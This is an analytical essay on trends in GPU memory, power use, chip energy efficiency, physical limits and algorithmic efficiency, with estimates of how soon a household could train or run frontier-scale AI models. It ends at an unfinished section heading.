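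Gaming cards use GDDR memory, which is cheaper and slower than HBM, and so do some of Nvidia's data-centre cards. For cards with GDDR, the growth rates that Del Sozzo and colleagues report imply that memory size doubles every 4.2 years and bandwidth every 5.8 years. Memory size has grown at a similar rate in two separate groups of products, which makes a doubling time of about four years fairly credible. Nvidia may also have a commercial reason to keep memory growth slow on gaming cards, since one with 80 gigabytes would compete with products that sell for ten times as much.

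The main alternative to a gaming card is a desktop or laptop with *unified memory*, a single pool shared by the processor and the graphics circuits. This pool can be much larger than a gaming card's own memory, as in Apple's 128-gigabyte M4 Max machines. It delivers fewer bytes per second than the memory on a top gaming card, so a large model fits but runs slowly.

All of this equipment became harder to buy cheaply in 2025 and 2026. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make both the HBM for AI chips and the ordinary memory in consumer electronics. Demand for HBM left less capacity for other memory, and Epoch AI reports that it pushed up prices for smartphones, cars and game consoles in 2025. Using data up to September 2026, the consultancy IntuitionLabs (2026) describes sold-out HBM supplies and upward pressure on the prices of personal computers and graphics cards.

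A graphics card's speed is fixed, so its price-performance falls when its price rises. The evidence suggests that price-performance for private buyers stalled in 2025 and 2026, and probably fell for memory, while data-centre buyers saw their best improvement for years. The size of the fall is uncertain because Epoch's price series covers only data-centre chips. The fall may also be temporary, because memory companies can build more factories. A cautious projection would assume that private buyers get no gain in memory per dollar over these two years and that growth resumes afterwards.

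The choice of trend can move a forecast date by years. If memory doubles about every four years, the top gaming card will go from 32 gigabytes in 2025 to 128 gigabytes in about 2033. A forecaster who instead used the 1.43-year doubling time for 16-bit speed would expect 128 gigabytes by the end of 2027.

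## Measuring growth in power use and energy efficiency

Chips have become faster partly by drawing more electricity. Del Sozzo and colleagues list power ratings of 170.9 watts for Nvidia's 2007 Tesla C870 and 1,100 watts for its 2025 B300. Between the two, 16-bit speed rose about 6,400-fold and power 6.4-fold, so operations per joule rose about a thousandfold. Only the gain in efficiency helps someone limited to an 1,800-watt household circuit, so a forecaster needs separate growth rates for power and efficiency. Knowing which power figure a published rate uses also helps, because machines often draw less than their rated power.

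### Rated power and metered power

A chip's data sheet gives its thermal design power (TDP), which is roughly the power the manufacturer expects the chip to draw under sustained full load, and therefore the heat the cooling system must remove. The fastest version of the H100 has a TDP of 700 watts. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) reports meter readings from H100s in Kestrel, a US government supercomputer. Each chip drew 72.5 watts when idle, about a tenth of its TDP, and about 695 watts while running Linpack, the matrix problem used to rank supercomputers. TDP is therefore a good estimate of the most power an H100 draws under sustained load.

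Between those extremes, power draw depends on the workload. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) found that changing only the numbers in a calculation could shift the draw by up to 100 watts, because random data make more transistors switch than constant data do. In the same experiments, the chips ran under power caps from 200 to 700 watts. Owners can set such caps themselves, so a home user can give up some speed to keep several cards below the circuit breaker's limit.

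The gap between rated and actual power draw is wider for whole servers. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combines power measurements from a server with eight H100s at Brookhaven National Laboratory with published benchmark data from a cloud company that had trained models across many such servers. Nvidia rates the server at 10.2 kilowatts, of which the eight GPUs account for 5.6. Even in demanding training runs, the average draw was at most 76% of the rating, or about 7.8 kilowatts.

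Many estimates of AI's energy use multiply rated power by hours of training. Newkirk and colleagues found that this method was wrong by 27 to 37%, while a model that predicted power from the amount of computing was wrong by about 11%. As with peak speeds, a constant percentage error doesn't change growth rates. The rating still matters when plugging a machine into a wall socket, because a high draw can trip the breaker even if the average is low.

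### From the chip to the building

A data centre also needs power for cooling and for equipment other than its AI chips. Operators describe part of this overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the facility's total electricity use divided by that of its computing equipment. A PUE of 1.4 means cooling, lighting and electrical losses add 40% to the electricity the computing equipment uses. PUE somewhat understates the electricity used for cooling, because fans inside the servers count as computing equipment.

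Epoch AI estimates the full overhead by multiplying three ratios. A server draws 1.53 times as much power as its GPUs, all the computing equipment draws 1.14 times as much as the servers, and the site draws 1.4 times as much as the computing equipment. The product is 2.44, so GPUs account for about 40% of the power at peak operation. The table applies these ratios to 1,000 watts of GPUs and rounds the shares.

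| Where the power goes | Watts | Share of site power |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 1,000 | 41% |
| Other parts of the servers, such as processors and storage | 530 | 22% |
| Network switches and management computers | 214 | 9% |
| Cooling, lighting and electrical losses | 698 | 29% |
| Whole site | 2,442 | 100% |

Other estimates of the chips' share of energy use are higher. Ritchie writes in *How much electricity does AI consume?* that GPUs can use 50 to 60% of the energy in the largest companies' data centres. Most of the disagreement seems to be about cooling. NVIDIA gives a PUE of around 1.25 for its Blackwell systems, and Epoch itself assumes about 1.2 for sites run by companies such as Google and Amazon. At 1.2, Epoch's other two ratios would put the GPUs' share at 48% and the servers' share at 73%, close to the 75% or so that Brookings gives for large data centres built for AI.

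The server ratio of 1.53 comes from the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack that holds 72 GPUs. Nvidia rates each GPU at up to 1,200 watts, so together they draw up to 86 kilowatts, while the full rack draws about 132 kilowatts. A rack of four older H100 servers is rated at 41 kilowatts. The newer rack is impractical to run at home because it needs liquid cooling and as much power as 73 household circuits.

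### Two estimates of efficiency growth

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that the energy efficiency of leading chips doubles every two years, which agrees with the 40% annual rate in its title. Epoch's later overview gives a conflicting doubling time of 2.7 years. This figure probably comes from Epoch's 2023 study of graphics cards, in which it found that efficiency doubled every 2.7 years for GPUs in general and every 3.0 years for those common in machine learning.

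Del Sozzo and colleagues report faster growth. For the best Nvidia chip of each year, 16-bit operations per joule rose 55.4% a year, doubling every 1.57 years. Speed grew 68.7% a year while power ratings grew 8.6% (1.687 / 1.086 ≈ 1.55). Across all 102 chips, power ratings rose only 4.6% a year. A card in a standard slot can draw at most about 300 watts, and 60 of the 102 chips are rated between 200 and 300 watts.

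Most of the gap between 40% and 55% annual growth has the same causes as the gap between the two groups' speed estimates, and power ratings explain little of it. The 55% figure includes the one-time switches to 16-bit arithmetic and tensor cores. Over ten years, 55.4% annual growth gives an 82-fold gain, nearly three times the gain from 40% growth.

Even 40% may be too high for 16-bit work on recent chips. The H100 does 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule at 16 bits, and the B300's ratings give 2.05 × 10¹², a gain of 45% in about three years, or 13% a year. If each chip uses the shortest format it supports, which is 8 bits for the H100 and 4 bits for the B300, the gain is about 4.5-fold. Most of the recent improvement has therefore come from using shorter numbers. Growth was faster over a slightly longer period. According to Epoch AI, the B200 of 2024 does roughly three times as much computation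 per watt as the A100 of 2020, a gain of 32% a year.

For projections from 2026, 40% a year is a reasonable central growth rate if it includes any remaining gains from shorter number formats. Adding another halving of precision on top would count the same gain twice. A cautious forecaster would also try 29% a year, which corresponds to doubling every 2.7 years.

All these rates are for arithmetic, but when one person runs a large model, fetching the weights from memory uses far more energy. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that a 16-bit operation uses about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and that reading one bit from memory uses about 5. Reading a 16-bit weight therefore takes about 80 picojoules, while the two operations that use it take 0.3. Storing the weight in 4 bits reduces the energy for reading it to 20 picojoules,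 which is still far more than the arithmetic uses.

Memory bandwidth per watt is thus a better measure for private use. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, it grew 19.4% a year among the best chips, doubling every 3.9 years. A forecaster who applied the 40% rate to a chatbot on a home machine would greatly overestimate its speed. The 40% rate suits training and data centres that serve many users at once.

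### Growth of sites and of the worldwide fleet

Site power grows much faster than chip power because companies keep installing more chips. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts of IT power (power for the computing equipment alone). Epoch assumes that Amazon's sites need 1.2 times their IT power in total (a PUE of 1.2), so the whole site would need about 1,240 megawatts, compared with the city of San Diego's average use of about 800 megawatts.

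Companies seldom publish these figures, so Epoch estimates them from satellite images, permits and company statements. If it knows how many chips a site has, it multiplies that number by the power each chip's server draws. Otherwise, it infers the power from the size and number of the cooling units, which is less reliable. About 80% of its estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The estimates are for the most power a site can draw, which may be well above what it draws on a given day.

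Axel Campos and Ben Cottier report in Epoch AI's *AI energy use* that the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is growth by a factor of 2.3 a year. This pace probably can't last long. The largest site on Epoch's list of projects under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028, while the trend would put the record at around 3,600 megawatts by then. A company could still start a larger site in time, since the fastest projects go from empty land to operation in under two years.

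Construction is a better guide to future power use than announcements. In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), Uptime Institute expects developers to build only half of the proposed data centres above 100 megawatts, and only half of those to reach their planned capacity. By this estimate, about a quarter of the announced power will be in active use, so forecasts based on announcements would be too high by a factor of about four.

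Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, roughly the peak demand of New York State. It multiplies the number of chips of each type by their TDP, then by 2.5 to account for servers, networks and cooling. Without the 2.5 multiplier, the chips alone would need 12 gigawatts, which fits the figure of over 10 gigawatts in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

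The 30-gigawatt estimate is based on the assumption that every chip ever sold is installed and running at full power. If servers average 76% of their rated power, as in the Brookhaven measurements, and cooling power falls in proportion, the total is about 23 gigawatts, before subtracting anything for idle or retired chips. The 30-gigawatt estimate is better as a measure of how much equipment exists than of how much electricity it uses.

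The computing capacity sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. If efficiency improves 1.4-fold a year, the power needed for each quarter's new chips grows about 1.8-fold a year. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) describes a similar rate, with data-centre power requirements doubling every year.

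Better efficiency has not reduced total power consumption because buyers spend the savings on more chips. Computation per watt and computation per dollar have improved at about the same rate, so a dollar's worth of AI chips still uses roughly as many watts as before, and power demand rises with spending. Ostrovsky calculates that if the trend continues, US AI data centres could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade, compared with the average of 120 gigawatts used by the country's entire industrial sector in 2025.

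### Checking efficiency against site records

Epoch's site data allow a rough check on the efficiency trend, because it tracks both the power and the computing capacity of each site. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing speed. The record stood at 100,000 in September 2024 and 760,000 in May 2026, and Epoch AI finds that it has doubled every seven months. Speed equals power times efficiency, so dividing the growth in computing by the growth in power gives the growth in efficiency:

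computing: 2^(12/7) = 3.28 times a year

power: 2^(12/10) = 2.30 times a year

implied efficiency: 3.28 / 2.30 = 1.43 times a year

The result of 43% a year is close to Epoch's 40% for individual chips, but the agreement is only weak evidence, because small errors in the two doubling times greatly change the implied growth in efficiency. If the true values were 7.5 and 9.5 months, which round to nearly the same figures, efficiency would grow 26% a year. With 6.5 and 10.5 months, it would grow 63%. The check can rule out a large error, such as efficiency not improving at all, but it isn't precise enough to distinguish 40% from 55%.

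The records for power and computing capacity don't always belong to the same site. New Carlisle had the most power in November 2026, but Epoch AI names Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, as the largest by computing capacity. Dividing one record by the other therefore mixes sites with different chips. Sites can also become more efficient without better chips. An H100 server's power rating is 1.82 times that of its GPUs, while the ratio for the GB200 rack is 1.53. That change alone lets a site give its GPUs about 19% more power from the same supply.

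### The same trends seen from a household

Rising site power and rising efficiency seem to have opposite effects on access. New Carlisle's computing equipment can draw as much power as 576,000 household circuits. With equally efficient chips, it would compute 576,000 times as fast as equipment on one household circuit. Better efficiency for both would not change this ratio, but the growth in site power would double it every ten months. After five years of that growth, the ratio for the largest site would be 64 times as large as it is now.

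But if efficiency improved by 40% a year, the household's circuit could also support 5.4 times as much computing after those five years. A forecast of whether private users can match the frontier has to account for site power, and their prospects are poor. New Carlisle's growth doesn't affect a forecast of whether they can reach a *fixed* capability.

To see how much training a household could do, suppose that someone runs chips as efficient as the H100 on a full 1,800-watt circuit for 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds. At a utilisation of 40%, meaning that the chips achieve 40% of their peak speed on average, the total is

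1,800 × (1.4 × 10¹²) × 0.4 × (7.78 × 10⁶) = 7.8 × 10²¹ FLOP

Ostrovsky estimates that recent frontier training runs used around 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly 13,000 times the household's total. The table shows how long efficiency growth alone would take to raise that total.

| Efficiency growth per year | Basis | Years to a tenfold gain | Years to 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | H100 to B300 at 16 bits | 19 | 77 |
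| 29% | Doubling every 2.7 years | 9.0 | 37 |
| 40% | Epoch's leading chips | 6.8 | 28 |
| 55.4% | Nvidia's best chip each year | 5.2 | 21 |

The calculation overestimates the computing a household could do, for several reasons. It assumes that the GPUs use all the power and the host computer uses none. Applying the server ratio of 1.53 leaves 1,180 watts for the GPUs and reduces the total to 5.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. US wiring practice also limits a load that runs for hours to 80% of the breaker's rating, or 1,440 watts, which further reduces the total to 4.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. The 40% utilisation is a data-centre figure, and a home machine with slow links between its cards might not reach it.

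Cooling needs power too. All of the electricity the machine uses ends up as heat, so it warms the room like a large electric heater running nonstop for three months. In summer, an air conditioner would have to remove that heat, probably on another circuit.

The price of the chips is a much bigger obstacle than electricity. At 1,800 watts, the machine would use about 3,900 kilowatt-hours in 90 days, which costs between $580 and $780 at US prices of 15 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. But 1,800 watts is enough to run about two and a half H100s, which cost $30,000 or more each. Gaming cards are a more realistic choice. Three RTX 4090s cost about $4,800 at their launch price and draw up to 450 watts each, which leaves 450 watts for the rest of the computer. At the same 40% utilisation, they would do 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days, which is 40% of the original estimate for about 6% of the price of the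 H100s.

A determined person could also find more power. Many American homes have a 240-volt circuit for a clothes dryer, which at 30 amperes carries 7,200 watts. This gives four times the computing, about as much as four years of efficiency growth at 40% a year, but the owner can only make that change once. Running for a year instead of 90 days multiplies the computing by four again. These choices move a forecast date by several years, so a forecast should state the power and running time it assumes.

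### How far efficiency can still rise

Growth at 40% can continue for 28 years only if chips keep getting more efficient for that long, and they probably can't, at least with present technology. Nearly all processors use CMOS (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor) transistors, which consume energy when they switch, when a signal charges a wire, and, to a small extent, when they leak current while idle.

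Under Dennard scaling, each generation of smaller transistors ran at a lower voltage. The energy needed to charge a wire or a transistor is half its capacitance times the square of the voltage, so a small drop in voltage saved a lot of power. But at very low voltages, transistors don't switch off completely and leak current. Ho and colleagues cite figures showing that leakage rose from about 0.01% of switching power when transistor features measured 1 micrometre to roughly 10% when they measured 0.1 micrometres. Designers then had to lower the voltage more slowly, and the easy gains in efficiency ended in the mid-2000s.

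Wires are now a large part of what limits energy efficiency. Smaller transistors use less energy, but a wire's capacitance per centimetre hardly changes with size and has not fallen much in the last decade or two. A better insulator could reduce it by a factor of four at most. Spacing the wires further apart would also reduce it, but signals would then have further to travel. Even light travels only 16 centimetres in one cycle at the H100's clock speed.

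Thermodynamics sets a lower limit on energy use. Landauer's principle states that erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Ho and colleagues estimate that a very lean circuit switches at least 30 transistors for each 4-bit operation. If every switch erased one bit and released only the minimum heat, one joule would be enough for about 10¹⁹ operations. The B300's ratings imply 1.3 × 10¹³ 4-bit operations per joule, so this upper bound on efficiency is almost a million times higher.

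No practical chip will come near that bound. A transistor that stores a bit with so little energy would lose it to random thermal motion, and storing the bit reliably takes ten to a hundred times more energy. Real chips also need control circuits around their multipliers. Allowing for both, Ho and colleagues assume between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch and between 30 and 3,000 switches per operation. Under these assumptions, switching alone limits a chip to between 3.3 × 10¹⁴ and 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule.

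Once they include wires and leakage, their central estimate for the CMOS limit is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, which they describe as roughly 200 times the efficiency of processors in 2023. The limit is about 370 times the efficiency given by Nvidia's ratings for the B300. This factor is larger, even though the B300 is a newer chip, because the 2023 baseline implied by their factor of 200 is higher than the B300's rated efficiency. They aim only to be right within an order of magnitude, so the remaining factor can be stated only as "a few hundred".

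At 40% growth a year, a 370-fold gain from the B300 would take until about 2043. If the limit were ten times higher or lower, that date would move by nearly seven years. Growth would probably slow well before then, as each further gain became harder. For forecasts that end in the early 2030s, the limit is too far away to matter much, and the recent slowdown in growth at 16-bit precision is a better reason for caution.

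Reversible computing could in principle go beyond these limits, because a reversible circuit avoids erasing information and recovers much of the energy stored in its transistors. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) projected that conventional processors would reach Landauer's limit within 15 to 60 years if efficiency kept doubling every 1.57 years. With a two-year doubling time, the range becomes roughly 20 to 80 years. Ho and colleagues leave reversible chips out of their estimate because such chips would require substantially different designs.

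The CMOS limit is a serious obstacle to training at home. At 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule and 40% utilisation, an 1,800-watt circuit would do 2.6 × 10²⁵ 4-bit operations in 90 days, about a quarter of a recent frontier training run. The full run would take about a year, even if the developer could do all of it in 4-bit arithmetic. Private users will be able to train such models much sooner or faster than this only if developers find ways to train them with less compute.

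## Estimating how fast software lowers the computing a capability needs

At 40% annual growth in chip efficiency, it would take 28 years before a household circuit could power a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 90 days. That calculation holds the requirement fixed, but developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. If the requirement fell by two-thirds each year while chip efficiency grew 40%, the gap would narrow 4.2-fold a year and the wait would shrink to about six and a half years. If the requirement fell by 90% each year, the wait would be about three and a half years. At that rate the hardware trend hardly matters, since assuming 29% growth instead of 40% would add only about six weeks.

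### Frontier progress and catch-up

*Algorithmic efficiency* describes how little training compute a given capability needs. Researchers usually report its growth as a yearly multiple. A threefold gain means this year's methods reach last year's capability with a third of the compute. The gains come from better network designs, training procedures and data.

Frontier progress and catch-up are different quantities, but many published estimates mix them. Frontier progress is how much further the best developers can get with a fixed amount of compute. Measuring it requires estimating how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match this year's best model. Nobody trains that hypothetical model, so researchers extrapolate from the results of smaller ones.

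Catch-up is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability level that someone has already reached. If one company reaches a test score with 10²⁵ FLOP and another matches it a year later with 10²⁴, catch-up was tenfold that year. Release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute are enough to measure it. Forecasts of diffusion need the catch-up rate because they concern capabilities that already exist at the frontier. Catch-up can also be faster than software progress at the frontier, because followers know that the goal is achievable, can often read how the leader did it, and can train their models on the leader's outputs.

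### Pre-training from 2012 to 2023

Developers train a language model in two stages. In *pre-training*, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. *Post-training* then teaches it to follow instructions, solve problems and use tools, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and an algorithm rewards success. Researchers measure pre-training by the model's *loss*, which falls as the model gets better at predicting text it has not seen.

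The best-known estimate covers only pre-training. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. They added time to the usual equation relating loss to size and data. In simple form,

loss = E + A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

where N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and t is the time in years. E is the loss that no amount of training removes, and A, B, α and β describe how quickly loss falls as models and datasets grow. The constants a and b measure progress. A model from year t performs as if it had e^(at) times its real number of parameters and e^(bt) times its real amount of data. Because training compute is proportional to N × D, the compute needed for a given loss falls by a factor of about e^(a+b) each year.

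The estimated compute needed for a given capability halved every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This is a 2.8-fold efficiency gain per year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Over the same period, growth in compute improved the models more than better methods did.

Other estimates are close to this one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, compares it with a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a threefold figure from *The Price of Progress* (2025). This agreement is only limited support, because the threefold figure measures something else. It is based on the falling price of *running* open models at a given test score, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The 2024 regression also has trouble separating the effects of better methods and more compute, because developers improved their methods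 and bought more compute in the same years.

### A common scale for different tests

Loss on a fixed text is a poor measure of models that owe much of their ability to post-training. Test scores capture that ability, but most tests become too easy within a year or two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by putting 179 models and 38 tests on one scale. It assumes that a model's score on a test rises with its capability along an S-shaped curve, reaching 50% when capability equals the test's difficulty. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared through other models that share tests with both.

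They then related each model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the capability gained per unit increase in ln F, where F is compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Model families, each trained by one developer with the same recipe at several sizes, give an average k of 0.168. With k fixed at that value, b can be calculated for each remaining model from its capability and compute. Among models that set capability records, b rose 0.297 a year. A developer could therefore cut ln F by 0.297 / 0.168 each year and still reach the same capability, which means the compute needed falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

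The weak point is k, which is based on twelve models from three generations of Llama, Meta's open-weight family. The first two generations give annual gains of fivefold and fourfold. Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold, and its developers' data don't obviously explain the difference. With all uncertainty included, the 2025 paper's range runs from no gain to fiftyfold.

The sixfold figure is an estimate of frontier progress. The capability of the best models rose 0.55 units a year over the whole period, so better methods would account for a little over half of the rise and extra compute for the rest. The team also tried to measure catch-up directly by comparing the training compute of successive models at the same capability level. The results ranged from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold, and the team put them in an appendix because it considered them unreliable.

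### The cheapest model at each level

Aaron Scher thought the direct method deserved more weight. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), he combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. The index averages ten tests. For each of several scores, Scher listed the models that reached it with less compute than any model before them, then fitted a line:

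log₁₀(least compute) = a − s × t

The compute needed for that score falls by a factor of 10^s a year. Because the models are finished products, this rate reflects the effects of post-training methods as well as pre-training, although the compute figures mostly leave out post-training compute.

| Index score reached | Period covered | Record-setting models | Annual fall in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
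| 5 | March 2023 to August 2025 | 7 | 16-fold |
| 10 | March 2023 to April 2024 | 3 | 70-fold |
| 15 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 6 | 11-fold |
| 20 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 8 | 9-fold |
| 25 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 7 | 210-fold |
| 30 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 5 | 17-fold |
| 35 | January to September 2025 | 5 | 26-fold |
| 40 | January to September 2025 | 6 | 16-fold |
| 45 | February to September 2025 | 6 | 30,000-fold |
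| 50 | August to September 2025 | 2 | 2-fold |
| 55 | August to September 2025 | 2 | 11-fold |
| 60 | August to September 2025 | 2 | 6-fold |

The median slope is equivalent to 16-fold a year. A weighted average, using weights Scher chose by judgement, is 57-fold, which he rounds to 60.

One critic objected that the result depended on two wasteful models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. On this view, both used more computing than their scores required, which made later models look remarkably efficient. It is plausible that the two models were wasteful. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports a similar suspicion about Grok 4, which xAI trained on more data than any earlier model but which was not markedly better than its smaller rivals.

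Scher replied with a leave-one-out test, removing one record-setting model at a time, finding the new record-setters and refitting the line. Llama 3.1 405B held a record at only one score, and even there it was not the most influential model. Without Grok 3, the line for a score of 45 still fell by a factor of more than 1,000 a year. Removing both models lowered the weighted average from 57-fold to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold. The critic accepted that the original claim was wrong.

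But the leave-one-out results also show how much the individual lines can depend on a single model. At a score of 40, the estimated annual gain ranges from about 9-fold to over 16,000-fold depending on which model is dropped. Leaving out the score of 45 reduces the weighted average from 57-fold to about 25-fold, while the median hardly moves. The line for that score starts with Grok 3, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less compute by Epoch's estimate, a difference too large to come from a week of improvement in methods.

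The longer series are more believable. Eight of the twelve lines cover less than a year, so their annual rates are extrapolated from a few months' change. The three that cover more than two years give annual rates of 16-, 11- and 9-fold. All three begin with GPT-4, which scored 21.5 and was the first model in the data to pass any of the lower marks. But GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 8.3, had already passed 5, and another weaker model may have passed 15. If those models used less compute than GPT-4, the lines for 5 and 15 are too steep. This problem affects the 9-fold line, for a score of 20, the least.

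Several other biases push the estimates up. The method picks the model with the least training compute at each capability level, so it is likely to select models whose compute Epoch has underestimated and usually leaves out those with overestimates. Scher's early drafts gave around 200-fold a year because the figures for a couple of models were wrong. Developers have also had more chance to train newer models for the tests in the index, and many of these models reason at length before answering, which replaces training compute with inference compute.

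Scher estimates that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and that Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, took 7.8 × 10²³. The newer model performed better with an eleventh of the training compute, a reduction equivalent to about 47-fold per year. But it generated about 60 million tokens to complete the index, compared with 8.5 million for the older model, and testing it cost ten times as much at the prices Scher considered most realistic.

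He forecast a twentyfold reduction for the following year, lower than his headline figure, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. He predicted that the least compute-intensive model to score 65 by September 29, 2026 would need about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, down from 3.8 × 10²⁴ a year earlier. The critic predicted 3 × 10²³, a 13-fold reduction. The two forecasts differ by a factor of only 1.6, despite the argument about method.

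### Gains that depend on scale

All of these regressions treat a better method as worth the same factor to everyone. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested that assumption by training small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most changes saved less than half the compute. Together, the changes made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times expected from multiplying their separate gains. Adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested brought the total to about 76-fold, while the 2024 regression implies about 22,000-fold over roughly the same period.

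The difference comes mostly from how the gains change with size. The largest innovation was the move from LSTMs, networks that read text one step at a time, to Transformers, which process a whole passage in parallel. As training budgets grow, a Transformer's loss falls faster than an LSTM's, so its advantage widens. In the experiments, this advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a high loss to 29-fold at a lower one. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives the early Transformer a 352-fold advantage.

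A better balance between model size and training data contributes another 3.7-fold at that scale, and innovations that help equally at every scale contribute 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, the three gains come to about 3,360-fold, and on a logarithmic scale 88% of that comes from the two that grow with compute. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments stopped at models of 29 million parameters, so the large figures depend on extending fitted curves far beyond that size. A modest error in the LSTM curve would change them considerably.

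The choice of baseline also affects the measured rate. Suppose developers adopt a design that is always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer and then keep enlarging their models. Efficiency appears to grow 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but against ordinary Transformers it doubled once and has not grown since. A long historical series can therefore show rapid progress that barely helps someone already using a modern design.

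For a person with little compute, the conclusion depends on how little they have. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better methods reduced the compute needed perhaps twentyfold, a smaller gain than Moore's law delivered. But the three gaming cards considered earlier could do 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days, about a quarter of the 2023 budget. Their owner already gets most of the gains from Transformers, and misses only those that appear in much larger runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers, in which one design saves 10% or so of the compute at 10²⁰ FLOP and three-quarters of it at 10²⁵.

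Scale dependence should also slow catch-up over time. Each fall in the compute requirement moves training to a smaller budget, where the newest methods help less. A rate measured as the requirement falls from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP therefore probably overstates how fast it will fall from 10²³ to 10²². Over a single year the correction may be small. In Davidson's example, an apparent gain of just over threefold drops to 2.5-fold when the new methods are applied with only the previous year's compute. Compounded over five years, a correction of that size would more than halve the total gain.

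Better data especially helps small trainers. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on every combination of each year's public training recipe and public dataset from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per model. On a set of fairly easy tests, better data cut the compute needed 12-fold and better models cut it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they give a 44-fold reduction over six years, or just under twofold a year. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection helps small models most because they have no capacity to spare for poor text. Small trainers can also download the datasets for free.

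### Learning from a stronger model

The small models' training data helps explain the gap between the estimate of twofold a year at small scale and Scher's nine- or sixteenfold. In *distillation*, a developer trains a model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. *Synthetic data* is a broader term for training text that a model has written, such as worked solutions to problems. Both provide examples much more useful than an average web page.

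Models trained on another model's output also make estimates of efficiency gains misleading. Suppose a company spends 10²⁶ FLOP training a teacher with 100 billion active parameters (those used for each token). Generating a trillion tokens with the teacher takes about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, and training a student with 10 billion parameters on those tokens takes another 6 × 10²². A database of training runs would normally list the student at 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of what the teacher needed. If the student matched an older model that had used 10²⁴, the regression would show a 17-fold gain in efficiency, even though most of the computing behind the student's performance went into training the teacher and generating the tokens.

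Whether to count the gain from distillation depends on what the estimate is for. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main estimate because they wanted to relate capability to the compute of the final training run. Scher included them, reasoning that strong models exist and developers will use them. Scher's choice is better for forecasting the spread of capabilities. A small actor can distill from a model that someone else trained, so a forecast that left out distillation would give dates that are too late.

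Distillation requires someone to train the teacher model first, so it can help other developers catch up faster without advancing the frontier. The student's developer also needs many of the teacher's outputs. They can generate as many as they want from an open-weight teacher, but a company that sells access can refuse suspicious customers. Distillation may also widen the gap between a small model's test scores and its practical skill.

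Distillation can't explain all of the progress. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to the 2026 essay on algorithmic progress, compares three families of models that include DeepMind's Gopher (2021) and Cerebras-GPT (2023). On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it finds a more than tenfold saving in compute without distillation or synthetic data. The result comes from a single, easy test, but it suggests that someone without a teacher model would still benefit from other advances.

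### The loss curves published in late 2026

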